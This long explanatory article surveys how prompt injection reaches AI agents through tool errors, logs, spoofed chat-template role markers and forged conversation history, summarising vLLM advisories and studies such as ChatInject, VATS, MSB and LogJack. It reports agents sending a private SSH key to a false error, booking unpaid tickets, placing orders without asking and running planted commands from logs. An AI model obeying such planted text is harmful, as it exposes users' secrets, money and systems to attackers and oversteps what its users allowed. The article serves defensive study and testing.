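The bookshop's application sends its prompts to an inference server, which may reject a malformed request before the model starts. The sender could have put any words in the request, and the error may repeat them, so this can look like another case of echoed input reaching a model.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces part of the error-handling code of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. Neither of the two error paths it shows adds the error message to a prompt. When a request causes an exception, the code logs the exception and sends its message to the client that made the request, in a reply with status 500 (internal server error). If something fails while the server is streaming an answer, the code sends the error message over the same connection.

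An attacker who sends such a request therefore gets the planted sentence back without influencing any model. The sentence could influence a model only if something outside the inference server passed it to one. The calling program might be an agent that passes the reply to its own model, for example when an assistant uses a second model as a translation tool. Or an engineer might ask an assistant that runs on a different model why the inference server keeps failing, and the assistant might read the planted sentence in the server's log. Tenable's list of services where outsiders could plant text includes Vertex AI Endpoints, Google's service for hosting models, so a company that hosts its own chatbot there could have been exposed in this way.

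### Words that return to their sender

Echoed input often reaches the model only in the session of the person who typed it. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot about an order but types an instruction to the model where the order number should go. The chatbot passes the instruction to the order tool, which replies that it has no such order and repeats the customer's words. The model's context now contains an error message that includes text written by an outsider.

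But the customer could have typed the same instruction as an ordinary message. The model already had the words before the tool repeated them, and only this customer receives the answer, so this is direct prompt injection with an extra step. That step could still help the attacker if the model gives more weight to tool output than to the user's messages, which varies by model. It doesn't give the attacker access to another person's session.

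The Model Context Protocol documentation gives an example of a tool that looks up notes by name. If the model asks for a note called "drafts" and none exists, the error repeats that name and lists the existing notes so that the model can choose one. The developer named all the notes in the example. If other people could create notes, a failed lookup in one person's session would add names written by strangers to the model's context. The list of existing notes would then carry more risk than the repeated name.

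Stored text can also reach a model outside the sender's session. If the bookshop's application logs the failed lookup, the engineer's assistant can later read the customer's instruction in the log, as with the student's User-Agent. Another agent can read the instruction if the chatbot copies the conversation into a support ticket. To find out whether an echo is dangerous, a developer has to trace everywhere the program sends it, including places the customer never sees.

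### An error that leaks a memory address

An error message can also help an attacker even if the model never reads it. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in version 0.14.1.

vLLM used the Python library PIL to open images sent to models that accept them. If a client sent a file that was not a valid image, PIL raised an exception whose message described the object that held the file, including its address in the server's memory. vLLM returned this message to the client.

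The leaked address helps an attacker get past a common defence called address space layout randomization, in which the operating system places a program's data at unpredictable locations. Without it, an attacker who finds a way to overwrite memory doesn't know which location to target, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to the record, the leak reduced the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could then combine the leak with a separate flaw in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images to run commands on the server. The combination has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, servers without a video model were not affected, and a default installation required no password.

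None of this is prompt injection, because the model did not have to read anything. The attacker sent a broken image and received an address in the error message. The record classifies the weakness as sensitive information in a log file. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in some of its products, classifies it as an error message that contains sensitive information, which fits better because the address went to the client. Under NIST's definition, the error is still part of the server's attack surface, since an attacker can use it to extract data. An attacker who went on to run commands on the server could read or change every prompt it handled without needing prompt injection.

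vLLM's developers fixed the leak with a function that removes memory addresses from error messages. Six days after they introduced it, they added a second interface for requests, in the format that Anthropic's models use, and its code did not call the function. The security researcher Kai Aizen later found five places in newer code that still returned exception messages without cleaning them, according to OSV, which lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected. Aizen rated the remaining leak as medium, at 5.3. A cleaning function protects only the code that calls it, and the same would be true of one that an agent's developers used to clean errors before passing them to a model.

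### Which layer is exposed

The application is usually the layer exposed to prompt injection through errors, because its code determines which tool output and log lines go into the model's context. The inference server processes this text but doesn't select it. Errors from the server and the gateway in front of it go back to the program that called them.

Some model providers combine these layers by running tools such as web search on their own machines and returning only the finished answer. The provider's code then handles any hostile error page, and the bookshop's developers may have no chance to remove it. If the bookshop has its own inference server, that server's errors are mainly a risk for leaks of the vLLM kind until someone gives an assistant access to its logs.

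## Outside text that imitates the model's own message format

The inference server puts labels around the log lines a model reads, though it doesn't choose those lines. It follows a chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with each model. This template is the conversation's own protocol, and an outsider who knows the format can imitate it.

Suppose the engineer asks the bookshop's assistant when the shop closes. In a typical template, the string begins with a start marker, the word "system", the shop's instructions and an end marker. The engineer's question follows in the same format, with the word "user" in place of "system". The string ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", so that the model continues with an answer. Tool results get markers too. *MetaBreak* (2025) describes OpenAI's Chat Markup Language as a widely accepted standard for such templates, though each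 family of models can have its own markers.

A start marker usually appears on screen as a short word between angle brackets. In the model's vocabulary, it is a control token, a single entry that developers reserve for this purpose. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can also spell out the same characters with ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose start marker can reach the model as one control token or as six ordinary ones. Both versions convert back to the same twelve characters, so a person reading the conversation's log can't tell which one the model received.

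This can go wrong without an attacker. For example, the shop might sell a textbook about language models, with a sample page that prints an end marker as an example. If the assistant fetches that page with a tool and the tokenizer turns the printed marker into the control token, the tool's message ends halfway down the page and the rest of the page falls outside it. An attacker would add a start marker, the word "user" and a request after the end marker.

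An outsider's role marker may become a control token, or it may remain ordinary text that only resembles one, like the typed line breaks in the OpenClaw test. A client can also forge a conversation without any markers if the application lets the client supply the list of messages.

### When outside text becomes a control token

The result depends on the software and its settings. Zhan and colleagues placed six chat and tool markers inside user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and the model received all of them as control tokens. Hugging Face has a tokenizer option, split_special_tokens, that encodes markers as ordinary text. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a setting that lets a hosted service reject text containing them. A filter could also delete the markers, but the sample page would then lose what it was meant to illustrate.

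Hugging Face's option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Developers often add the markers around tool calls and tool results without declaring them special, so the option leaves those markers as single tokens. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which shared 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one tool-related marker that an attacker could use. A deployer of one of these models could turn the option on and reasonably, but wrongly, believe that the problem was solved.

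Protocol text can carry these markers. A User-Agent header has room for them and allows angle brackets. Clients normally percent-encode angle brackets in a path, so the tokenizer wouldn't recognize a marker there unless the application had decoded the path first. OpenClaw's fix, which removes control and formatting characters from headers, would probably leave a role marker intact because the marker consists of ordinary printable characters.

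### How much the forged format helps an attacker

Chang, Jun and Lee (*ChatInject*, 2025) measured what a forged template adds to an ordinary injection. They planted instructions in tool results on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives a model a simulated tool result and checks whether the model then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs longer tasks, here involving a messaging service, travel bookings and a bank. An AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the agent completes every step of the planted task.

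The plain attack consisted of an attention-grabbing preface and an instruction. The ChatInject version used the target model's own format to label the preface as a system message and the instruction as a user message. Across six open models, whose templates are public, the forged format raised the average success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo.

Chang and colleagues also planted seven-turn conversations in which an invented user explained why the task was necessary and an invented assistant agreed to do it. These conversations succeeded in 52.33% of InjecAgent cases when each turn was wrapped in the model's markers, compared with an average of about 8% when the turns had plain labels.

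The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the basic ChatInject attack raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57.3% on GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template gives an attacker less to imitate because it has only a light separator between messages.

The makers of three closed models keep their templates private, so the researchers borrowed templates from open models. Grok-3 followed the plain-text attack in 2.3% of InjecAgent cases and the version in Google's Gemma 3 format in 50.9%. Other borrowed formats did worse than plain text against GPT-4o. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can put several formats around the same instruction, which worked better than plain text on all three open models tested. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current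 ones.

ChatInject's main comparison changes both the text and the tokens, so it doesn't show whether the attack needs real control tokens or just text that looks like a template. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving models the same characters in different encodings. Their forged text closed the tool's message, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opened a user message. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 400 InjecAgent cases where the attacker's tool would do direct harm.

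| Model | Role labels in plain words | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

Spelling out a marker also makes the input longer, and the extra length alone might affect the model. Zhan and colleagues checked this by keeping the control tokens and breaking up ordinary words elsewhere until the token counts matched. The success rate changed by less than two percentage points.

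For three of the four models, the attack works mostly because of the control tokens. But on Qwen3-8B, markers in ordinary text worked three times out of four. When the researchers turned off its reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, that rate fell to 35.8%, while attacks with control tokens did slightly better than before. Qwen3-8B seems able to tell from how the text looks that a new message is supposed to have begun, but it often needs to reason to do so.

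Deng and colleagues had earlier reported that splitting the markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B, because the probability the model gave to the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change, but found that the same split lowered the attack success rate by 54 points. Deng's measure was so close to its maximum that it could hardly show an effect.

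Models probably learn this preference in training. Developers use control tokens only at real boundaries between messages, so a model can learn that new instructions may follow a control token. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after their training as assistants and found that this training strengthened the preference for control tokens in all three. On full AgentDojo tasks, control tokens raised attackers' success by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B, compared with the same markers written as ordinary text.

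### Markers that only look real

Even if the tokenizer splits every marker, the model can still read the characters. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether current models can tell imitated messages from real ones. They planted text in tool results to imitate the end of the result, a reply from the model and a new request from the user. The tokenizer encoded all of it as ordinary text.

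A model might refuse a suspicious task no matter who asks, so the researchers also had the real user request the same tasks, using AgentDojo's office tasks and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 completed the planted task in 47.8% of cases when the request was forged and 49.8% when it came from the real user. Across the six models, forged requests worked between 63% and 104% as often as real ones. The 104% result was for Claude Opus 5, where the difference between forged and real requests was within the margin of error.

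In a simpler test, both the user's task and the planted one were everyday chores such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The imitation succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. These results show that models mistook a tool's text for the user's, but not that they would carry out an obviously harmful request.

The main AgentDojo test also made the attack easier, because the planted text reached the model with its quotation marks and line breaks unescaped. When Edelman and colleagues restored the benchmark's usual output format, YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. When they used JSON, a format common in logs, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the attack worked on both models at more than 80% of the rate for real requests. Ordinary formatting of tool output can stop an imitation,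 but evidently not reliably.

A model could avoid the mistake by finding the most recent control token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers could do this. But in ordinary training data, a model can also get the right answer by looking for anything resembling a marker, or by judging what the text sounds like, so training on that data doesn't penalize these shortcuts.

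The researchers tested which shortcuts models take by giving them conversations with misleading cues and asking whether a certain phrase came from a tool. Fake markers around random web text often fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, while misleading content without fake markers rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

An attacker may not need role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different role markers, so the classifiers could learn to tell roles apart only by the markers. When they labelled a whole conversation as user text, the classifiers still rated the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and 2% user.

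In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but a separate test points to style as a cause. Ye and colleagues forged reasoning that argued for a harmful request, and it succeeded 61% of the time. When they kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic phrasing, the rate fell to 10%.

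On this account, a model could give a log line phrased like a user's request some of the user's authority, even if the line contains no markers. Ye and colleagues tested chat messages and web pages, so it is unclear how far this holds for logs. An application may also wrap log lines in its own tags, which an attacker can imitate in the same way by planting a closing tag.

### Forged conversation history

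Many model services keep no memory between requests, so the application sends the whole conversation each time. If the bookshop's chatbot stores that conversation in the customer's browser and accepts whatever the browser returns, the customer can edit it, just as a client can set its own User-Agent. The customer could add an assistant message that promises a refund, or the result of a tool call that never happened. The inference server would give these additions genuine control tokens because the application had labeled them as assistant or tool messages.

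Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes what such a forgery could achieve. Amit is a researcher at the security company Akamai, and the target is Varda, a fictional travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and issue bookings. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker questions Varda and studies its refusals, to learn its rules, its tools and the form of a payment record. Varda will book only if the conversation contains a successful payment, and the booking tool requires a transaction number from the payment tool.
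2. The attacker puts a fake payment result into the conversation history and asks for the booking. Varda finds a payment on record and issues a ticket that nobody has paid for.

Varda doesn't exist, so the scenario provides no success rate, and a real model might notice the forgery or ask for payment again. The weak point in the design is that the booking service relies on Varda to have checked the payment, and Varda relies on the conversation. Amit recommends that every service behind the agent check its own inputs, for example by looking up the transaction number in the database.

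The attacker here is the customer, so this is direct prompt injection. The student who wrote in the bookshop's log couldn't do the same, because her words arrive inside a tool result. She could imitate a message there, but she has no control over the list of messages.

### Which of these problems have exact fixes

Control tokens in outside text are a parsing bug, and Zhan and colleagues describe an exact fix. The server encodes outside text separately, with a tokenizer that has no step for recognizing markers. Unlike Hugging Face's option, this also covers the tool-related markers. In every configuration they ran, outside text produced no control tokens. The fix required no training and left all 562 harmless tool results they checked unchanged. The server must know which parts of the input are untrusted and keep them separate until after tokenization, because an ordinary tokenizer given the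 whole conversation as one string would turn the markers into control tokens.

The application can also use conventional methods against forged history, either keeping the conversation on its own server or signing it so that any change is detectable. Amit's database check protects the booking even when the model treats the fake payment as real.

There is no comparable fix for text that only resembles a marker, because attackers can keep changing the spelling and the outcome depends on how the model interprets it. Zhan and colleagues tested at least 115 spellings per model against their own fix. The most effective spelling for each model still succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.0% without the fix, and in 70.4% on GLM-4.5, compared with 72.0%. On three of the four models, the most effective spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents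 in a similar way. Finding such tokens requires the model's weights, which are public for these models. Random changes can also work. Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters, enough to get past a filter that looks for exact markers, and the attacks still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tested.

Training a model against known imitations helps it resist those and similar ones, but may not protect it against much else. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake markers and another to resist misleading content. Each copy did very well on new examples of what it had trained on. But the copy trained on fake markers did not get better at resisting misleading content, and the copy trained on misleading content still failed when the fake markers were in Qwen's own format.

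## Whether models trust an error more than other text

An attacker who forges role markers is trying to give text the user's authority, but an error message may already have some authority of its own. Developers pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and when an error states what went wrong and what to do next, following it is usually right. An attacker who plants an instruction in an error may therefore benefit from behavior that developers want.

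Suppose the bookshop's assistant checks a price on a publisher's website, and the site's operator wants the shop's customer list. The site could return the price with a request to email the list, or it could return an error that presents emailing the list as a requirement for the price check. According to the implied-authority claim, the error will work more often than the request because it is an error. The rival claim is that models follow instructions in any kind of tool output, including errors, and that any difference in success comes from the wording.

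Whether models trust errors more than other text affects which text developers should worry about most. It matters less for the student's line, which reaches the model in a successful result rather than an error.

### A calculator that demanded a private key

Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, demonstrated a false error for the security company CyberArk. He wrote a calculator tool with a harmless description and a spare text field among its inputs. The attack went like this:

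1. The model called the tool to add two numbers.
2. The tool returned an error claiming that it needed the user's private SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other computers, in the spare field.
3. The model read the file with a different tool and called the calculator again, with the key.
4. The calculator returned the correct sum, so nothing looked wrong.

In another version, the tool was legitimate and passed on whatever a weather website returned. The site answered an ordinary request with status 400 ("bad request") and a demand for the key. After the agent sent the key, the site returned the temperature. This attacker needs to control only a website that the agent visits. Kosman points out that the site could return normal responses while developers test the agent and send the false error later.

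Kosman's explanation is that the model mistakes the demand for a legitimate step in fixing the failure. That is plausible, but he does not name the model or report a success rate, and he did not try the same demand in a successful result. His demonstrations show that a false error can work, but not whether it works better than other text.

### The VATS experiment

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) compared errors with successful results. They hypothesized that errors carry "implicit authority" and that they put a model into a "corrective reasoning mode" in which it skips its usual scrutiny. VATS (Vulnerability Analysis of Tool Streams) is a program that rewrites an attack many times and keeps the versions that work best.

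The attacker in their test controls one tool, which searches a collection of code. The victim is a developer's assistant with that tool and four others, for sending email, reading files, sending web requests and logging in. Its neutral system prompt tells the model to use its judgment when a tool fails, and allows it to retry, try something else or ask the user.

When the model searches the code, the hostile tool returns an error claiming that the login has expired. The error asks the model to email a list of the workspace's files to the attacker's address before trying again. From this starting text, VATS makes seven kinds of change:

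- the type of error, such as an expired login, a compliance block or too many requests
- the phrasing of the instruction, for instance as a command, a fix or something that has already happened
- the amount of official-looking detail, such as policy numbers
- the position of the instruction within the message
- the use of general names or ones specific to MCP
- the degree of urgency
- the wording, with everything else kept the same

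VATS keeps the three most successful versions from each round and changes them again, until the improvement falls below five percentage points. It produced 39 or 40 error versions for each model.

Patel and Pai measured whether the model took the attacker's action, whether it failed to flag the instruction as suspicious, and whether it abandoned the user's task. More than 80% of the responses included tool calls, so they could usually check directly whether the model had tried to send the email. For the rest, they used another model to judge the response and checked the results by hand.

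They also wrote three baselines that place the planted instruction inside a successful search result. The table shows how often each model took the attacker's action.

| Model | Success baselines | Unmodified error | Best error version | All error versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
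| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 100% | 46% |

GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged an instruction that they followed, while GPT-5.5 flagged 44% of those it followed. Qwen3-Coder abandoned the code search in 88% of cases, more often than it obeyed the attacker. A false error can therefore stop an agent from doing its job even when the theft fails.

This is good evidence that planted errors can steer recent models running without a product's protections. Every model followed at least one version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 followed the first text Patel and Pai wrote. They did so even though the assistant had a login tool, the obvious remedy for an expired login.

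### Where "triples" comes from

The abstract of *VATS* makes the stronger claim that error-path injection "triples" the success rate of standard indirect prompt injection. The unmodified error averaged a 50% success rate, three times the baselines' average of 16.7%.

Those averages rest on very few results. Qwen3-Coder followed two of its three baselines, hence its 67%, and the other three models followed none, so the baselines succeeded two times in twelve. The unmodified error succeeded on two of the four models. Each error version scored either 0% or 100% on each model, so Patel and Pai may have run each one only once. If the sixteen results are independent and errors have no advantage, a gap at least this favourable to errors would occur by chance about one time in four.

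The average also hides differences between the models. When the instruction moved into an error, compliance rose from 0% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 but fell from 67% to 0% for Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5.5 did not follow the instruction in the baselines or in the unmodified error. Half of the models therefore ignored the unmodified error, which would be surprising if models generally trusted errors more than other text.

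The 100% figures for the best versions are weak evidence that models trust errors more than other text, because they are the best of about 40 attempts and VATS never varied the baselines. Suppose one wording in ten worked, whether it appeared in an error or a success message. A set of 40 wordings would then have about a 99% chance of containing at least one that worked, while a set of three would have only a 27% chance.

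Compliance over all versions is a fairer measure, though it still overstates how well errors work, because VATS built each new round on the versions that had worked. Even so, Qwen3-Coder followed 65% of the error versions, about the same as its baseline rate. If successful results worked as often as the error versions did, three baselines would still all fail about 38% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 46% on GPT-5.5 and about 4% on GLM-5.1. Only the GLM-5.1 results, then, give much sign that errors had an advantage.

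The baselines also differ from the errors in what they request and the reason they give. Patel and Pai describe the instructions as identical, but the baseline they print asks the model to email its search results out for indexing and labels the request as important. The error asks for a list of files, supposedly to restore access. A model that reads the baseline already has what the user wanted, so sending the email does nothing for the user. The error makes the email a condition of finishing the search. This gives the error a better pretext, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pretext from the effect of presenting the request as an error.

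Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 45% of the error versions as suspicious and GPT-5.5 flagged 51%, while no model flagged any of the baselines. This goes against the hypothesis that errors are less likely than other text to arouse a model's suspicion. However, some error versions were deliberately conspicuous, with urgent warnings and threats of a lockout, so the results don't show that errors generally arouse more suspicion.

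### The position of the instruction

Patel and Pai conclude that the instruction's position matters most. In the unmodified error, the instruction comes last. Placing it between the explanation of the error and a further harmless-looking sentence was the only single change that made all four models comply. Putting it at the start worked only on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1.

However, according to the new last sentence, the system will recover automatically once the model completes the step. The change therefore both moved the instruction and gave the model an extra reason to comply, and either could explain the result.

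It could also be luck that one change worked on all four models. Patel and Pai list nine changes from the first round, of which three worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, four on GPT-5.5, eight on GLM-5.1 and five on Qwen3-Coder. If those successes were scattered at random among the nine changes, at least one change would work on all four models slightly more than half the time. Testing many different errors in the same position would settle this, but VATS used variations on one error.

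### What the models wrote while reasoning

Patel and Pai also looked for a corrective reasoning mode in the written reasoning of GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took five planted texts that had each worked on at least one model, and ran each text three times per model as a structured error and three times in a baseline form.

GLM-5.1 described the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the procedure in 53% of its responses to the structured errors. Its baseline responses never did this, and some identified the instruction as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro either discussed the danger and refused, or complied without mentioning safety.

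But the baseline here was apparently also an error. GLM-5.1's printed reasoning in that condition refers to "the error message", and Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotes a complaint about too many requests. The comparison therefore seems to be between an error in a structured data format and an error in plain text. It suggests that official-looking formatting helps an attacker, but it doesn't test whether models trust errors more than successful results.

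Patel and Pai write that the existence of a distinct corrective reasoning mode "remains speculative", and that confirming it would require studying what happens inside the models.

### The same attacks against finished products

Patel and Pai tried the same planted texts on two finished coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Neither agent followed any of the texts, and both flagged the instructions as attempts to steal data.

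Patel and Pai offer two explanations. First, the products had protections that the test assistant lacked: instruction files for agents in the code repository, and checks that flag risky commands and ask the user to approve them. Second, the agents did not need the broken tool. Both could search the code with grep, a standard search command, so they treated the error as the failure of an optional tool and finished the job without it. Patel and Pai acknowledge that the agents might have followed the instructions in the error if they had had no alternative.

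They did not test the explanations separately, for example by removing grep and leaving the protections in place, so the result does not show which one mattered or whether either was enough alone. If the availability of grep was decisive, that would suggest that a false error works in large part because it appears to offer the only way forward. An attacker could try to create the same impression in a successful result, for instance by returning half of the matches and requiring an email before returning the rest.

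The products' success also limits what the main experiment can predict. Patel and Pai deliberately used a neutral system prompt to measure the models with as little protection as possible, and they note that stronger prompts may reduce the risk. Their results apply most directly to agents that developers build for themselves with few safeguards.

### Other comparisons of errors with ordinary output

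No other team appears to have repeated the VATS experiment, but three benchmarks bear on the same question.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same malicious tasks in different ways. In the false-error version, a fake error message from a tool makes following the malicious instruction a condition of getting a result. In the impersonation version, the tool's reply is written as if the user had sent it, ending the earlier task and setting an urgent new one. In the retrieval version, a legitimate tool fetches a document that contains the instruction.

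On average, false errors succeeded 39.2% of the time, impersonation 45.7% and retrieved documents 20%. False errors did better than retrieved documents on nine of the ten models, which fits the implied-authority claim. But they did worse than impersonation on six, even though the impersonating reply reported no failure. The order also depended heavily on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet followed 65.9% of false errors and 46.9% of impersonations, while GPT-4o-mini followed 64.9% and 91.8%. GPT-5 followed only 1.3% of false errors but 30% of the instructions in retrieved documents. Each wrapping has its own wording and pretext, so this benchmark does not isolate the effect of an error either. The models are also all more than a year old.

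*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared false errors with hijacked return values, which are tool results that contain an attacker's instruction. The figures below are for agents without added defences.

| Where the instruction was | Cases | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False error | 150 | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| Hijacked return value | 272 | 75.4% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary data, such as emails | 949 | 38.9% | 16.7% |

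False errors worked slightly less often than hijacked return values on both models, but the gaps of about eight points could be chance with this many cases. Both kinds of attack worked much better than instructions in ordinary data. However, the hijacked return values are not cleanly separate from errors. In one case, a tool that should report a bank balance returns a fake system crash message with a demand for payment to prevent data loss, which an engineer would probably also call an error.

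Lin and colleagues explain these results by arguing that models treat everything that seems to come from the tool itself as operating rules, with errors given no special status over descriptions or results. In their view, this is why models that are better at following instructions are more vulnerable.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Risky-Bench*, which tested seven agents that ordered food, helped customers in shops and booked travel. Attacks that altered the replies of internal tools, such as the one that creates an order, succeeded more than 80% of the time on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all three settings. Instructions placed elsewhere in the agents' surroundings, such as in product descriptions, succeeded only 11.1% of the time on average in the food-delivery tasks. In one case, a forged reply after a successful order led even the usually cautious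 Claude Haiku 4.5 to place orders without asking the user. Turning on the models' reasoning usually made attacks through tool replies more successful. *Risky-Bench* does not report errors separately in its main results, so these findings show trust in tools generally.

Across these benchmarks, models tend to trust text that seems to come from the tool itself more than text the tool has fetched from elsewhere. A false error usually looks like the tool's own output, and so does a forged confirmation. That would explain much of why injections work better in errors than in emails and web pages, even if models don't trust errors in particular. It would also mean that models trust the student's log line less, unless they mistake her words for the log reader's output. The explanation is still tentative, because none of these studies kept the wording the same while changing the apparent source.

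### What a fair comparison would need

Wording can make a large difference even when no tool has failed. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) added instructions to ordinary tool results in 20 office scenarios, varying the wording but not the requested action or target. When the instruction was in the first tool's result, GPT-4o-mini followed a plain version in 25% of scenarios, a version styled as an official order in 60%, and one that assigned the model a new role in 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Rashidi tested only with the official style, never took the attacker's action, partly because it often called too few tools to reach the planted text.

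Even with 20 scenarios for each wording, the gap between the plain and official versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Rashidi compared the other wordings only with the official version, but the same test applied to the plain and role-assigning versions gives a p-value of about 0.004, so wording probably did matter. VATS had three baselines in a single scenario, which is far too few to measure such effects.

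A fair test of whether models trust errors more than other text would keep the injected instruction, its purpose and its target the same in every version. It would independently vary whether the tool reports a failure and whether the text claims that the model must follow the instruction to finish the user's task. If errors still worked better with that claim held constant, models would seem to give the failure itself some authority. If the advantage disappeared, attackers could get the same benefit by putting the claim in a successful result.

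The test would also have to give successful results the same chance to improve as errors. VATS could vary both the same number of times, then try the best of each on tasks that it had not used for the search. To detect a real increase from 17% to 50% four times out of five, researchers would need about 30 independent scenarios for each version. For a gap of eight percentage points, like the one between false errors and hijacked return values, they would need about 500.

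Researchers could also test whether a formal error label affects the model's response. VATS marked its failures inside the text of an ordinary tool message, while MCP has a separate isError field that an application may or may not show to the model. A model might react to the label, to the description of a failure, or only to the claim that it must do something before it can continue.

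## How often models act on instructions found in logs

An assistant that opens a log is usually looking for a fix, so a line that suggests one looks useful. Two studies from spring 2026 measured how models respond when an attacker has written that line. One tested models that could ask to run commands, and the other tested a model that had no tools and only assessed suspicious traffic.

### Planted repairs in cloud logs

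*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug software on Amazon's cloud. Shah stored 42 items in real Amazon services, including application logs, error reports, automated build output and records of account activity. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a command that would help an attacker, such as one to widen a program's permissions, copy data to an outside address, or download and run a program.

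Shah introduced some of the planted commands with a prominent statement that they overrode the system's rules. Others looked like maintenance notes. A typical disguised item contained a report that a service lacked permission for an operation, a reference by number to an invented company procedure, and a command that would grant the service very broad rights. In the remaining items, Shah split the command across several lines or embedded it in structured data.

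The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The program around it recorded the commands without executing them, so the results show what the models tried to do. Shah ran each item five times on eight models under each of three system prompts:

- The "active" prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- The "passive" prompt added an instruction to report its findings and not to carry out any fixes.
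- The "encouraged" prompt told the agent to carry out any fix it identified.

The table shows the results under the active prompt. The 32 attack items gave 160 trials per model, and the benign items gave 50. A model counts as having run the planted command only if its first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on benign logs | Flagged the injection |
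|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
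| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The three models with the highest rates were also the oldest, with releases in 2024 or the first half of 2025.

The intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the 160 trials as independent, but each item was tested five times, and trials of the same item tended to give the same result. GPT-4o, for example, followed the instruction in one disguised item in all five trials and in one blunt item in none. If every item gave the same result each time, there would be only 32 independent observations per model. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then run from about 35% to 71%, and the upper limit for Sonnet 4.6 would rise from 2.3% to about 11%.

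Models that recognized the blunt items failed consistently on disguised ones. Devstral 2 ran one planted command in all five trials and defended it by writing that "The resolution is documented in the logs". Following a fix documented in the logs is a reasonable way to debug software if only trusted colleagues write the logs.

Six of the attack items would have let the attacker run their own code on the machine. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to run such a command in 29 of 30 trials, and GPT-4o in 22. Neither Claude model did under any of the three prompts. Telling the agent to carry out fixes raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19, a drop that Shah does not explain.

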